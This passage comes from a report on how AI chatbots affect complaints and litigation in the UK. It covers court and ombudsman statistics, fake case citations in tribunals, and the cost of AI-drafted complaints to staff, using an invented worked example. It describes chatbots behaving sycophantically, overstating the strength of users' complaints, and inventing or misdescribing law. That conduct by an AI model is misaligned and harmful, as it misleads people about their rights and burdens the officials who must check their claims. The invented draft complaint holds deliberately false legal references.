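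Results from courts are less encouraging. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which someone had no lawyer had long been about 11%, but it reached 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The growth was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that these data cannot prove that AI caused the rise. A critic in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* adds that such filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, well before chatbots.

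*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked at about 2.8 million court filings and their results. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, but *The New Pro Se* reports no link between AI-assisted drafting and better outcomes.

This can be consistent with the study of financial complaints. A company can settle a complaint because refunding a fee is cheaper than arguing, but a judge has to test the law and the evidence, which better writing does not improve. AI may also lead more people with weaker claims to sue, which can keep the average success rate flat even if AI helps each claimant a little.

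The court studies apply less well to complaints against public bodies. US federal courts charge a $405 filing fee and set strict formal requirements, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, whereas a council charges nothing and accepts an email. The studies are a better guide to what might happen to a British litigant in person in the county court.

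### Invented and misdescribed law

The error that gets the most attention is citing a legal authority that does not exist. Counsel's *Fake cases* quotes October 2025 guidance for judges, which defines AI hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate". A language model writes by predicting likely text, and English case citations follow a regular pattern of name, year, court and number. A model that does not look the case up can therefore produce a citation that is correctly formatted but wrong.

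A barrister who was suing the tax commentator Dan Neidle sent him a letter containing three kinds of citation error. One case, "Aaronson v Channel 4", was invented. Another was real, but the letter summarised it wrongly. A third had the citation number of a dispute about a mother seeking to be reunited with her children. According to Good Law Project's *Fake law*, Neidle asked ChatGPT about the cases and got exactly the same mistakes. The barrister accepted responsibility for the errors and said the letter was not meant for use in court. If a barrister can miss such errors, a tenant writing their own complaint has little chance of noticing them.

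People without lawyers have made the same mistakes in appeals against public bodies. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer appealing against a penalty gave the tax tribunal nine earlier decisions, none of them genuine. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were fake, but her appeal failed. In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), a father disputing a tax charge on child benefit used AI to write a well-organised argument, but the tribunal found that many of the cases in it did not support his points. This error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a search for the case name brings up a real judgment.

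By August 2025, Doughty Street Chambers (2025) had listed 12 incidents of false citations in UK courts, and more have occurred since. Exall (2026), a barrister who writes about civil procedure, describes a January ruling on two authorities that did not contain the words attributed to them, and a November ruling in a case where AI had added words to legislation. In June a claimant argued that an opponent who ignores a formal notice to admit facts has thereby admitted them. No such rule exists, and Exall suspects that AI invented it.

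### What the courts do about it

Courts are strict with lawyers who cite fictitious cases, but more lenient with people who represent themselves. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a homeless man's case against a London council, the High Court ordered his barrister and the law centre representing him to pay £2,000 each after the barrister cited five cases that did not exist. In *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), about a pandemic support payment, the Upper Tribunal did not consider a man highly culpable for relying on fictitious decisions. He had no legal training and might not have understood that they were fictitious.

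Judges' patience with people who cite fake cases has limits. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), Mr Justice Kerr considered contempt proceedings against two litigants in person who had produced a summary of a fake case. He narrowly decided against it because he doubted that a court could be sure they knew the case was fake. Kingsley Napley (2026) describes a similar warning to an unregulated representative whom a disciplinary tribunal had struck off as a solicitor in 2011. There was no regulator to refer him to. People who pay a cheap representative to handle their appeal can therefore still end up with a chatbot's false citations.

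For most litigants in person, the more likely penalties are losing the argument and paying costs. A court can strike out a claim that shows no reasonable grounds or breaks court rules. In small claims the loser does not normally pay the winner's legal fees, but unreasonable behaviour is an exception. RPC's *Costs recovered in the Small Claims Track* reports that a litigant in person had to pay £17,500, almost twice the value of her claim, after she refused to withdraw sprawling allegations of dishonesty. There is no suggestion that she used AI, but a chatbot makes allegations like these very easy to write.

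A council or an ombudsman won't strike out a complaint or order costs, as a court might. If the council missed a bin collection, a false citation in the complaint doesn't change that. But it wastes the time of whoever looks for the case, and may make them doubt the rest of the letter.

Suspicion of AI use can also go too far. In New Law Journal's *AI in the dock*, the legal academic Alan Ma warns that judges have begun to discount submissions that look as if ChatGPT wrote them, and that this penalises litigants in person who used AI honestly. Counsel says that AI use was only alleged or suspected in some of the cases it collected. A misquoted judgment does not prove AI use, since people misquoted judgments before chatbots existed.

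### Law from another country, and law that never passed

A chatbot can cite a real rule that doesn't apply in the UK. The guidance for judges warns that chatbots' view of the law is often based heavily on American law, and it lists American spelling as a possible sign of AI use. The tribunal in *Harber* noticed that several of the supposedly British decisions used the spelling "favor".

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within the UK, where it is harder to spot. Someone complaining to a Scottish council might quote the English ombudsman's Code, which allows ten working days for a first-stage answer after the acknowledgement. The Scottish procedure normally allows five, so the complainant would be citing a genuine document but giving the council too much time.

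Bills cause a similar problem, because press releases, guides and articles about what tenants "will" be able to do stay online even if the bill fails. The lettings director Ben Stokes told Partington (2026), in *AI fuelling rise in overblown and inaccurate tenant complaints, agents warn*, that AI tools were drawing on old proposals such as the Conservative government's Renters' Reform Bill. That bill never became law, and Parliament later passed the Renters' Rights Act, which has different rules and a confusingly similar name. Stokes's staff have to check letters that rely on these proposals and point tenants towards the correct law.

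Letting agents receive these complaints and have an interest in calling them unfounded, but anyone can check whether the agents are right on this point.

### Claims that grow, and letters that grow with them

Stokes also thinks that AI leads people to "blow small situations out of proportion". That is harder to judge, since a leak that seems small to an agent may not seem small to the person living with it. A Scottish ruling that Exall reported in September 2026 is better evidence. The claimants had used AI and made the right points in their written case, but they lacked evidence for much of it. A chatbot asked for a strong claim may add allegations of distress, discrimination or negligence because successful claims often include them. The complainant then has to prove things they never meant to allege.

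A larger claim is not inflated if the facts support it. Hopkins, who had the debt collectors' letters as evidence, said that with a better model he would probably have claimed around £5,000 and included harassment. The judge indicated that he would have awarded more than £750 for distress if Hopkins had asked.

Length causes trouble even when every sentence is true. In another case Exall reported in September, a litigant used ChatGPT to draft a "skeleton argument", the short outline that a party gives the judge before a hearing. The limit was 20 pages, but the draft had 300 pages and 132,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a judge would have needed almost nine hours to read it once. The court held that the litigant was still responsible for keeping to the rules.

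Complaints rarely get anywhere near that, but even a few pages can hide the point. Letting agents told Partington that they now get long, intricate complaints where they used to get a phone call or a short message, which they could often settle in one conversation. Greg Tsuman, a past president of the agents' trade body, said his firm uses AI to summarise them. So a tenant may type three sentences, which one chatbot expands to four pages and another cuts back to three sentences that may no longer make the tenant's point.

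### The agreeable chatbot

Many of these errors start with a chatbot that agrees too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being told they are right. Tsuman says AI can make tenants think their complaint is stronger than it is. As an agent, he has an interest in thinking so, but Hopkins, who won with AI and recommends it, also says current models tend to tell people what they want to hear, "which is dangerous".

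False confidence matters most when the other side makes an offer. Someone whose chatbot has praised every draft may turn down a fair offer from a council without realising that it is the best they will get. Hopkins refused an offer from SSE that was higher than the court's eventual award, but he knew what he might be giving up. The offer came with a confidentiality clause, and he wanted the story in public.

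### One complaint, before and after

The following example is invented. Dennis is 74 and uses a walking frame. His council agreed to collect his bin from beside his front door, but the crew keeps missing it. He asks a chatbot for "the strongest possible complaint" and gets 1,100 words, which begin:

> I write to raise a formal complaint of the utmost gravity concerning the Council's systemic and discriminatory failure to discharge its statutory obligations. This conduct constitutes a flagrant breach of the Americans with Disabilities Act and of my fundamental human rights, and has caused me profound and irreparable harm. I demand compensation of £10,000 and the immediate dismissal of those responsible.

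Further down, the draft relies on a court ruling that does not exist and a waste collection bill that Parliament never passed. The missed collections first appear in the ninth paragraph, and only two of the four have dates. Dennis starts again. This time he asks for four things in order: what happened, what the council did wrong, how it affected him and what he wants. He tells the chatbot to use only facts that he has given it. The new version has about 140 words:

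> In June 2026 the council agreed in writing to collect my bin from beside my front door, because I use a walking frame and cannot take it to the kerb. The crew missed it on 22 September, 6 October, 20 October and 3 November. I reported each missed collection the next day, and each time the council marked my report as resolved. I attach the council's letter and my four report numbers. The council did not do what it had agreed, and closed my reports without solving the problem. Bags stood by my door for a month, and on 23 October I paid a waste company £40 to remove them. I attach the receipt. Please apologise, refund the £40, explain why staff closed my reports, and tell me how the crew will know to come to my door.

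The new letter cites no law and doesn't need to, because the complaint is that the council broke its own written promise. If a complaint does depend on a legal rule, one correct reference is enough. The basic check, according to Lee in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, is that the authority exists and says what the writer claims. The checks below need no legal training.

| Error | How to catch it |
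|---|---|
| Invented case | Search for it on the National Archives' free Find Case Law site. If it isn't there, leave it out |
| Real case, wrong summary | Open the judgment and find the passage that supports the point |
| Extra words in a statute | Compare the quotation with the text on legislation.gov.uk |
| Law from another country | Check that the Act or code covers the right part of the UK |
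| Bill that never became law | Look it up on Parliament's website and check for Royal Assent, then check that the Act is in force |
| Inflated claim | Match every allegation to a date, document or witness, and delete those that have none |
| Buried issue | Give the letter to a friend for one minute, then ask what went wrong and what the writer wants |
| False confidence | Open a new conversation, paste in the complaint and ask for the council's best reply |

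Dennis tries the last of these. The chatbot suggests that the council might blame a locked gate. His gate has no lock, so he adds a sentence saying so and attaches a photograph.

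## How far have complaints risen, and how much of the rise is due to AI?

Official figures show that complaints to public bodies have risen steeply since 2022. AI very probably accounts for some of the rise, but nobody has measured how much. It adds to the number of complaints only when it leads people to complain who would otherwise have kept quiet or settled for a phone call. A council officer reading a resident's complaint about his bin might guess that a chatbot helped him write it, but can't tell whether he would have complained without one.

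### Complaints received and cases decided

An ombudsman's total depends on the stage at which it counts its work. In 2024-25 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's contact centre took more than 123,000 enquiries, but the office accepted 9,692 complaints for investigation, according to its *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025). National Health Executive gives a third figure, over 43,000 complaints considered in a year, up more than 14%.

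The number of complaints received is the best guide to how many people are complaining. The number decided also depends on how many caseworkers the office has, and may include complaints that arrived the year before.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 19,702 complaints and enquiries in 2015-16, according to The MJ's *Rise in upheld ombudsman complaints*, and more than 16,500 the next year, according to The MJ's *Local government complaints increase*. Local Government Lawyer reported that the total was down to 15,488 by 2022-23, a financial year that ended four months after ChatGPT's release. The ombudsman's *Review of Local Government Complaints 2024-2025* gives 20,773 complaints for 2024-25, and its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* gives 27,625 for 2025-26. Complaints rose by 16% in the first of those years and 33% in the second.

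Complaints about English councils fell before ChatGPT's release and rose quickly after it, which fits an AI explanation, but part of the rise only reversed the earlier fall. The 2024-25 total was a record, but it was only 5% higher than the 2015-16 total. The 2025-26 total is about 40% higher. These comparisons are approximate, because the older totals include enquiries and the ombudsman publishes more than one count. For 2024-25, *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* gives 22,010 complaints and enquiries. The year 2020-21 is not a fair starting point either, because the ombudsman accepted no new complaints for three months of the pandemic, according to its statistics for *Cornwall Council*.

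In Wales the rise was well under way before ChatGPT. *‘Staggering’ rise in Ombudsman complaints* (Shipton, 2025) reported that new complaints to the Welsh ombudsman grew by 43% between 2019-20 and 2024-25. The published percentages imply that the office received roughly 2,260 complaints about public services in 2019-20, 2,790 in 2022-23 and 3,232 in 2024-25. About half of the increase had therefore happened by the end of 2022-23, when ChatGPT had been available for only a few months. The number then rose by 29% in one year, to 4,183, according to the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales. Complaints about health boards rose fastest, by 42%.

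The Housing Ombudsman's main figure is the number of determinations, which are decisions made after an investigation. It rose from 7,082 in 2024-25 (*Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*) to 8,783 in 2025-26 (Housing Ombudsman, 2026).

| Ombudsman | What the figures count | 2022-23 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Rise in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Government and Social Care | Complaints received | 15,488 | 20,773 | 27,625 | 33% |
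| Wales | Public service complaints received | about 2,790 | 3,232 | 4,183 | 29% |
| Housing | Cases decided | about 5,000 | 7,082 | 8,783 | 24% |

Caseloads also grew at the other public service ombudsmen between 2022-23 and 2024-25, by 25% at the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, 27% in Northern Ireland and 39% in Scotland. The offices count different stages of their work, so their totals cannot be added together to give a national figure.

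Most complaints never reach an ombudsman, and figures for the earlier stages are patchier. The NHS received more than 256,000 written complaints in a year, nearly double the number a decade earlier, according to National Health Executive. *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (Eichler, 2026) reported that formal complaints to the council rose by 27% in 2025-26 to 783, over twice as many as four years earlier. Its complaints team also handled 40% more service requests. The council noticed more AI-drafted complaints. Complaints about it to the ombudsman rose by 32%, almost exactly the national rate, so the cause of the increase does not seem to be specific to Wiltshire.

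### Freedom of information requests

Government departments received 46,545 FOI requests in 2025, up 21% from 38,536 in 2024, according to *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026). Rosenbaum, who runs training courses on FOI, thinks AI is probably one cause, since a chatbot may suggest a request as well as draft it.

The wider total of freedom of information (FOI) requests to central government is a poor guide to the effect of AI. It reached 23,547 in the second quarter of 2025, the most since records began, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025). But more than a third of those requests went to the National Archives. Its *Performance and steps for improvement* shows 33,533 requests in 2025, of which about 30,000 were for military service records. The Ministry of Defence has been transferring millions of these files to the archive since 2021. The ministry used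 to treat applications for them as routine business rather than FOI requests, so the transfer alone would have pushed up the total.

The departments' own figures are cleaner, but they show growth slowing. Departments received 11,517 requests in the first quarter of 2026, only 239 more than a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). If AI caused most of the 21% jump in 2025, it is odd that growth nearly stopped while chatbots were still spreading, though this is only one quarter of data.

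Nobody collects FOI figures centrally for councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and many large public bodies do not publish their own. Pembrokeshire County Council does, in *Freedom of Information/Environmental Information Regulations*. It completed just over 800 requests in both 2020 and 2021, 858 in 2022, 1,027 in 2023 and 1,253 in 2025. The timing fits the spread of chatbots well. But the council completed only 588 in the first half of 2026, so the growth may have paused there too. Rosenbaum mentions unfinished research by Ben Worthy of Birkbeck, University of London, whose findings on councils are consistent with some increase linked to AI.

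### Complaints about private businesses

Complaints about some private businesses have grown in a similar way, which suggests that worse public services are not the whole explanation. The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, according to *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026). Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose by about 54% over its own last two years.

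The similarity suggests a cause that public services and private firms share, such as AI or a greater general willingness to complain. But the Renters' Rights Act has also brought major changes specific to private renting, and the Property Ombudsman lists the new law and greater awareness of rights alongside AI as reasons for the increase.

Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* compared more bodies of both kinds, using three years of monthly figures obtained through FOI requests from a dozen UK complaints bodies, including those for financial services, pensions and lawyers. The broad trend was upward, though the monthly figures fluctuated, sometimes for mundane reasons. The Pensions Ombudsman's figures swung wildly in mid-2023 because its online form was out of action and people rushed to complain when it came back. None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. Rosenbaum calls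 the evidence for it circumstantial and anecdotal, but would be surprised if AI had played no part.

### Other reasons why people complain more

Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, put the 33% rise down to "a serious and growing gap between what residents expect and what they are receiving". Michelle Morris, the ombudsman for Wales, called her office's record year a clear sign of pressure on public services. Neither mentioned AI when announcing the figures, although the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman says the Welsh office is one of three that have noticed a significant increase in AI-written complaints.

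The gap Clarke describes can widen because services get worse or because people expect more. A chatbot can raise expectations even if the service stays the same. Maria, for example, did not know she could insist on an inspection within ten working days until she asked her chatbot. So Clarke could be right about the gap even if AI helped to widen it.

Support for children with special educational needs is the clearest example of a failing service. In 2024-25 the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman found fault in 91% of complaints about education and children's services, according to *Children's complaints still dominate Ombudsman casework in 2024-25*. In 2025-26, special needs support accounted for more than a third of all complaints it upheld. The ombudsman cites University of Manchester research that traces many of the problems behind complaints to national failures such as inadequate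 funding and too few educational psychologists. Parents had these reasons to complain before chatbots existed, and education and children's services were already the main source of concern in 2016-17.

Yet special needs cannot explain why complaints rose in every area the ombudsman covers. Complaints about benefits and tax grew fastest, by 65%, followed by housing at 46% and children's services at 41%. Complaints about adult social care grew by 22%, according to the ombudsman's *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually* (2026). The slower growth there slightly supports an AI explanation, because JUSTICE's survey found that older people with disputes were less likely to have asked a chatbot. But this is weak evidence, since sons and daughters often complain on a parent's behalf. Squeezed council budgets could also have raised complaints across many services at once.

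The Housing Ombudsman investigated 43% more complaints about repairs in 2024-25. Leaks, damp, mould and heating problems were behind the increase, and the Ombudsman thought residents had become more aware of their rights. The first phase of Awaab's Law began in October 2025, halfway through the 2025-26 financial year, so it may have added to that year's complaints but cannot explain the earlier growth. The change in May 2026 that let more people complain about council housing came too late to explain any of the 33% rise.

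Publicity is another possible cause. In Wales, 52% of the public have heard of the ombudsman, the highest share yet. Better complaint handling can also increase the number of complaints. The consultancy Housemark analysed the Housing Ombudsman's data and found that better-performing landlords receive more first-stage complaints than others but settle a greater share of them without the ombudsman.

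Chatbots also tell people about ombudsmen. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office believes this was partly because AI tools suggest it to people who ask for help with the EU administration (European Ombudsman, 2026). If someone in Britain learned about an ombudsman this way, a survey could count them as evidence of greater public awareness without recording that AI was the cause.

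### Putting a number on AI's share

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman attributes rising demand to pressure on services, greater awareness and AI. It does not estimate how much each contributes, describes the causes as "insufficiently understood" and is commissioning research into demand for its own service.

Even an exact count of AI-assisted complaints would not show how much of the rise is due to AI, because some people might have complained anyway. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 6,852 more complaints in 2025-26 than in the year before. If chatbots helped with 30% of the year's complaints, that would be about 8,300, more than the entire increase. But AI would account for none of the increase if all those people would have complained without it. If a quarter of them would not have, AI would have added about 2,100 complaints, or 30% of the increase.

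To replace the invented 30% with a real figure, JUSTICE's survey found that 16.3% of people with a recent legal dispute in the winter of 2025-26 had asked a chatbot about it. If the same was true of the ombudsman's complainants, chatbots played a part in about 4,500 complaints. That equals two-thirds of the increase, but AI could explain that much only if none of those people would have complained without a chatbot. Many surely would have, so the true share would be a good deal lower.

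This ceiling may be too low, because people who persist as far as an ombudsman may well use chatbots more than other people with disputes do. Rosenbaum notes that one study found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the US federal financial regulator, and use has probably grown since. If a third of the English ombudsman's complainants used chatbots, then by this calculation AI could have caused the whole increase.

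Earlier technology shows that convenience alone can have an effect of this size. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. They also cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help in dealing with government. Gemini has more than a billion monthly users, so even 1% is a large number of requests.

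### Eighty-four possible cases of "agentic flooding"

Schmitz and colleagues also made the broadest attempt so far to find out where AI is adding to governments' work. They call it "agentic flooding" when AI causes a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service and the surge substantially strains the service. The term covers ordinary chatbots that can use tools such as web search, as well as software that acts alone, so it includes requests from people who paste a chatbot's text into a council's web form.

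The researchers looked at 13 areas of government in 12 countries. For each combination, such as health services in France, they asked a language model with web search to list services that AI might be flooding. This produced 2,288 candidates. The researchers dropped a few, and language models then gathered evidence on the rest and recommended which to keep. One of the researchers reviewed every recommendation. To enter the dataset, a case had to pass three tests:

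- **Mechanism:** there is a specific, plausible way in which AI makes the service easier to use, such as drafting a complaint that people can send online.
- **Change:** an official statement or another good source shows that demand has changed in a way that fits the mechanism. A rising line on a chart is not enough.
- **Attribution:** the government body, or a reputable outside source, has linked the change to AI.

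Only 84 candidate cases passed, fewer than one in 25, and they came from 11 jurisdictions. The attribution requirement ruled out the most candidates. Government officials had pointed to AI in 58 of the 84, and only outside sources had done so in the other 26.

Requests had become more complex in 76 of the 84 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both had happened in 42 cases, and in another 34 requests had become more complex with no recorded rise in number. Complexity may be over-represented because staff can link it to AI more easily than a rise in numbers.

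Schmitz and colleagues single out two UK cases in which they recorded greater volume and complexity. One is the online service for claiming money through the courts. The other is public consultation on local plans, the documents in which councils set out where building may take place. The researchers rank the money claims among the more serious cases in the dataset. Successful claimants receive money, and until recently difficult paperwork kept the number of claims down. Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, are in a similar position. Some of them largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Planning consultations offer no financial reward, but anyone can respond in free text.

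The dataset cannot show that AI caused any of these surges. The researchers included every case partly because somebody had already blamed AI, so the cases cannot be used to test whether AI was responsible. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released. The researchers collected only services with an apparent surge, so they cannot say how common surges are. They may also have missed cases in which AI had increased demand but nobody had said so publicly. They acknowledge these limits and make no causal or statistical claims.

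One argument for attributing the rise to AI is that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials may not be independent, because they read similar news stories about AI. A manager who has just read one is more likely to notice a chatbot's phrasing in the next complaint and to blame AI for the number of complaints. The officials' evidence is stronger on the complexity of complaints, which they see in the letters, than on why more letters arrive.

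### Are the extra complaints weaker?

Wiltshire Council found that AI-drafted complaints can contain factual errors, wrong legal references and mistakes about the council's responsibilities. A complaint with such errors can still be justified, so a better test of whether complaints have merit is whether ombudsmen find fault less often as complaints increase.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's figures are mixed. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services* gives those for 2025-26.

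| Complaints about councils in England | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20,773 | 27,625 | +6,852 |
| Decided | 19,660 | 22,006 | +2,346 |
| Investigated | 4,298 | 4,335 | +37 |
| Upheld | 3,552 | 3,707 | +155 |

This ombudsman chooses which cases to investigate and calculates its uphold rate from those cases alone. That rate rose from 83% to about 86%, but upheld complaints fell from 18% to 17% of all decisions. The ombudsman made 2,346 more decisions than the year before and upheld 155 more complaints, equal to about 7% of the additional decisions.

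Some of these complaints were probably weak. When a chatbot sends people to the ombudsman before the council has had time to reply, the ombudsman has to turn them away. The European Ombudsman had a similar experience in 2025, when it received 1,226 more complaints but opened only 77 more inquiries. But an office with a fixed number of investigators cannot investigate a third more cases just because a third more people write to it. The ombudsman also found 20% more cases in which the council had already dealt with the complaint properly, which may reflect better handling by councils more than frivolous complaints. And it received about 5,600 more complaints than it decided, so the strength of many of the new ones is still unknown.

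Scotland's uphold rate fell from 86% in 2024-25 to 81% in 2025-26. But the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *2025-26 Complaints statistics* show only 163 cases closed after a full investigation, so the drop amounts to about eight cases.

The Housing Ombudsman decides far more cases after a full investigation, so its figures allow a better test. Its uphold rate fell from 71% to 62% in 2025-26, partly because the ombudsman changed its method. It now examines how the landlord handled the formal complaint in every full investigation, not only when the resident objects to the handling. Without this change, the rate would have fallen from 68% to 65%. The 68% appears to exclude all findings on complaint handling, since removing them from the 2024-25 figures gives the same result.

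Multiplying the number of cases by each pair of rates gives a rough idea of how the additional cases turned out:

| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Increase | Share of additional cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 7,082 | 8,783 | 1,701 | |
| Upheld, without the change of method (68%, then 65%) | about 4,800 | about 5,700 | about 900 | about half |
| Upheld, using the headline rates (71%, then 62%) | about 5,000 | about 5,400 | about 400 | about a quarter |

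The headline rates measure different things in the two years, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. It suggests that the ombudsman upheld roughly half of the additional cases. This is lower than the previous year's 68%, but far too high for the additional complaints to have been mostly groundless.

Multiplying cases by these uphold rates gives only an approximate number of upheld cases, partly because the rates are shares of findings, not cases. One case can produce several findings, such as one about a leak and another about a rude reply. In 2024-25 the ombudsman made 14,420 findings in its 7,082 cases and upheld 10,235 of those findings.

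The 1,701 "additional" cases come from a calculation and cannot be identified in the files. The calculation assumes that the other 7,082 would have succeeded at the old rate, but if landlords improved, the rate would have fallen for both old and new kinds of complaint. It also cannot show AI's effect, because the ombudsman does not publish separate results for AI-assisted complaints. And it leaves out complaints that never reached a determination, which are most likely to include the weakest ones.

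The figures for repairs provide a check that avoids some of these problems. In 2024-25, findings about the condition of homes rose by 43%, from 4,092 to 5,839, but the ombudsman upheld repair complaints at the same rate as the year before, 73%.

The fall in the share of findings upheld in 2025-26 is also much smaller if it includes cases where the landlord failed the resident but had already put things right through its own procedure. The ombudsman calls this "reasonable redress" and does not count it as upheld. Such findings rose from 13% to 20% of the total. Counting both these and upheld findings, the landlord had done something wrong in 84% of findings in 2024-25 and 82% in 2025-26.

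## What does an AI-assisted complaint cost the body that receives it?

A complaint takes staff time whether or not it is justified. Nobody knows how much more time an AI-assisted complaint takes. No UK public body appears to have timed its staff on complaints made with and without AI, or to have published a current cost per complaint. Most of the evidence is statements by people who handle complaints and by lawyers who advise them. Following one complaint through a council helps in judging those statements, because a long letter adds work at some steps and almost none at others.

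### One complaint, step by step

Dennis, the 74-year-old whose bin the crew kept missing, got two drafts from his chatbot. One had 1,100 words of accusations and legal errors, and the other had about 140 words of facts. The table compares what might happen if he sent each one. All the times are invented, on the assumption that an officer investigates fully.

| Step | Short version (minutes) | Long version (minutes) | Extra |
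|---|---|---|---|
| Log and acknowledge | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Find the actual grievances | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Check the legal claims | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Gather records and speak to staff | 85 | 95 | 10 |
| Draft the reply | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Get a manager's approval | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Answer one follow-up letter | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 270 | 90 |

Logging a ten-page complaint takes no longer than logging a one-page complaint, and software can do part of it. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Guide for complaint managers* gives sample wording for an automatic reply. The organisation then sends a further acknowledgement to confirm that it has accepted the complaint.

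The long version takes longer to handle mainly because the officer has to work out what is wrong. Reading the extra 960 words takes only about four minutes at 250 words a minute. The officer spends the rest of the extra time deciding which sentences are allegations, and perhaps phoning Dennis to check. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, describes staff struggling to work out both the complaint and the remedy the person wants. Eichler reported that Wiltshire Council also found the core issue harder to identify in AI-drafted complaints.

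The officer can dismiss the Americans with Disabilities Act at a glance, but showing that a court ruling does not exist takes longer, because a failed search may only mean that the officer mistyped the name. Dennis may have a good legal point even though he cited the wrong law. British equality law requires councils to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so the officer still has to consider whether the missed collections breached that duty.

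The time it takes to gather records depends mainly on what happened. The officer needs the council's June letter, the crew's logs and Dennis's four reports, however he writes his complaint. The long version adds ten minutes because it gives only two of the four dates. An extra allegation can add more time than several pages of rhetoric. If the chatbot had accused the crew of singling Dennis out, the officer would have had to interview them, which would have added far more than ten minutes.

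Drafting and approval take somewhat longer because there are more points to answer. If the complainant threatens legal action, the council may also need its solicitors, whose time is not included in the table. Trowers & Hamlins finds such threats more common in AI-assisted submissions, even when the underlying problem is fairly simple.

Follow-up letters could easily take up the most staff time. Dennis can paste the council's answer into his chatbot and have a two-page reply within a minute, while the council still has to investigate fairly and give reasons. CMS calls this an "uneven playing field". If each reply takes 25 minutes to read, check against the file and answer, four more take 100 minutes, which is more than the 90 minutes the long complaint added. If Dennis goes to stage 2, a different person has to read the whole file.

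The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025) describes an extreme version of this in employment disputes, where some people had sent a tribunal "dozens and dozens of pieces of correspondence". The length and speed suggested that chatbots had written them. Sometimes a complainant sends such a letter instead of the documents requested, and a caseworker has to ask again. In *Using AI to contact us*, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner tells complainants to send the documents it has asked for, not another AI-drafted response.

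The table also leaves out early settlement, which takes the least time. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman expects councils to look for complaints they can answer early, and to be able to resolve most first-stage complaints promptly. An officer with Dennis's short letter might phone the depot, apologise and refund his £40 within half an hour. The same officer is less likely to try this with someone who wants £10,000 and several dismissals. If the tone of the long version rules out a quick settlement, the complaint takes four and a half hours to handle instead of half an hour.

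### When complaints become both longer and more numerous

Suppose a team receives 100 complaints a month and spends three hours on each, for a total of 300 hours. If it receives a third more complaints but each still takes three hours, it needs 400 hours. If it still receives 100 but each takes 4.5 hours, it needs 450. If both changes happen, it has about 133 complaints at 4.5 hours each and needs 600 hours, double the original workload (1⅓ × 1½ = 2).

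These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the average complaint takes 50% longer. If only half of the 133 complaints took 4.5 hours and the rest still took three, the total would be about 500 hours. The average would reach 4.5 hours only if each of the longer complaints took six. A manager who knows how many complaints arrive but not how long they take can't tell which of these applies.

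Wiltshire received 783 formal complaints in 2025-26, up from about 617 the year before. If each took three hours in the earlier year and 4.5 in the later one, the work would have grown from about 1,850 hours to about 3,520, a difference of roughly one full-time post. That is minor for a large council but a serious gap for a small complaints team, which in Wiltshire also handled 2,384 service requests.

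Pricing those hours also means assuming an hourly rate, here the flat £25 that regulations from 2004 set for staff time on FOI requests. At that rate, Dennis's short complaint would cost the council £75 and his long one £112.50, and Wiltshire's additional hours about £42,000 a year. Salaries have risen a great deal since 2004, so the true figures would be higher.

AI multiplies the work less when a public body doesn't owe each person a reply. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, points out that a resident could now use AI to scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to each application. Even so, 200 objections about the same parking problem take little more thought than 20, although staff still have to log them and check them for anything new. Complaints take more work because each one needs its own investigation and reply.

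### What councils, schools and the NHS report

In August 2026, Newport City Council adopted a complaints policy that calls AI use a personal choice but makes residents responsible for what they send. The council warned that inaccurate information "may affect our ability to understand and respond to the issues raised" (Thomas, 2026, *Council warns residents of AI complaint risks*). In November, Thomas reported the council's view that AI-assisted messages threatened to add to staff workloads and obscure important issues, and were a challenge for the wider public sector. The council's concern matches the second step in the table, where an officer has to find the grievance. Neither report estimates the staff hours involved.

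Wallace (2026), in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*, reported that residents complaining to Ceredigion, another Welsh council, had cited laws from England or further afield that do not apply in Wales. An English Act is more trouble for a Welsh officer than an American one, because some English legislation does apply in Wales and the officer has to check whether this Act does.

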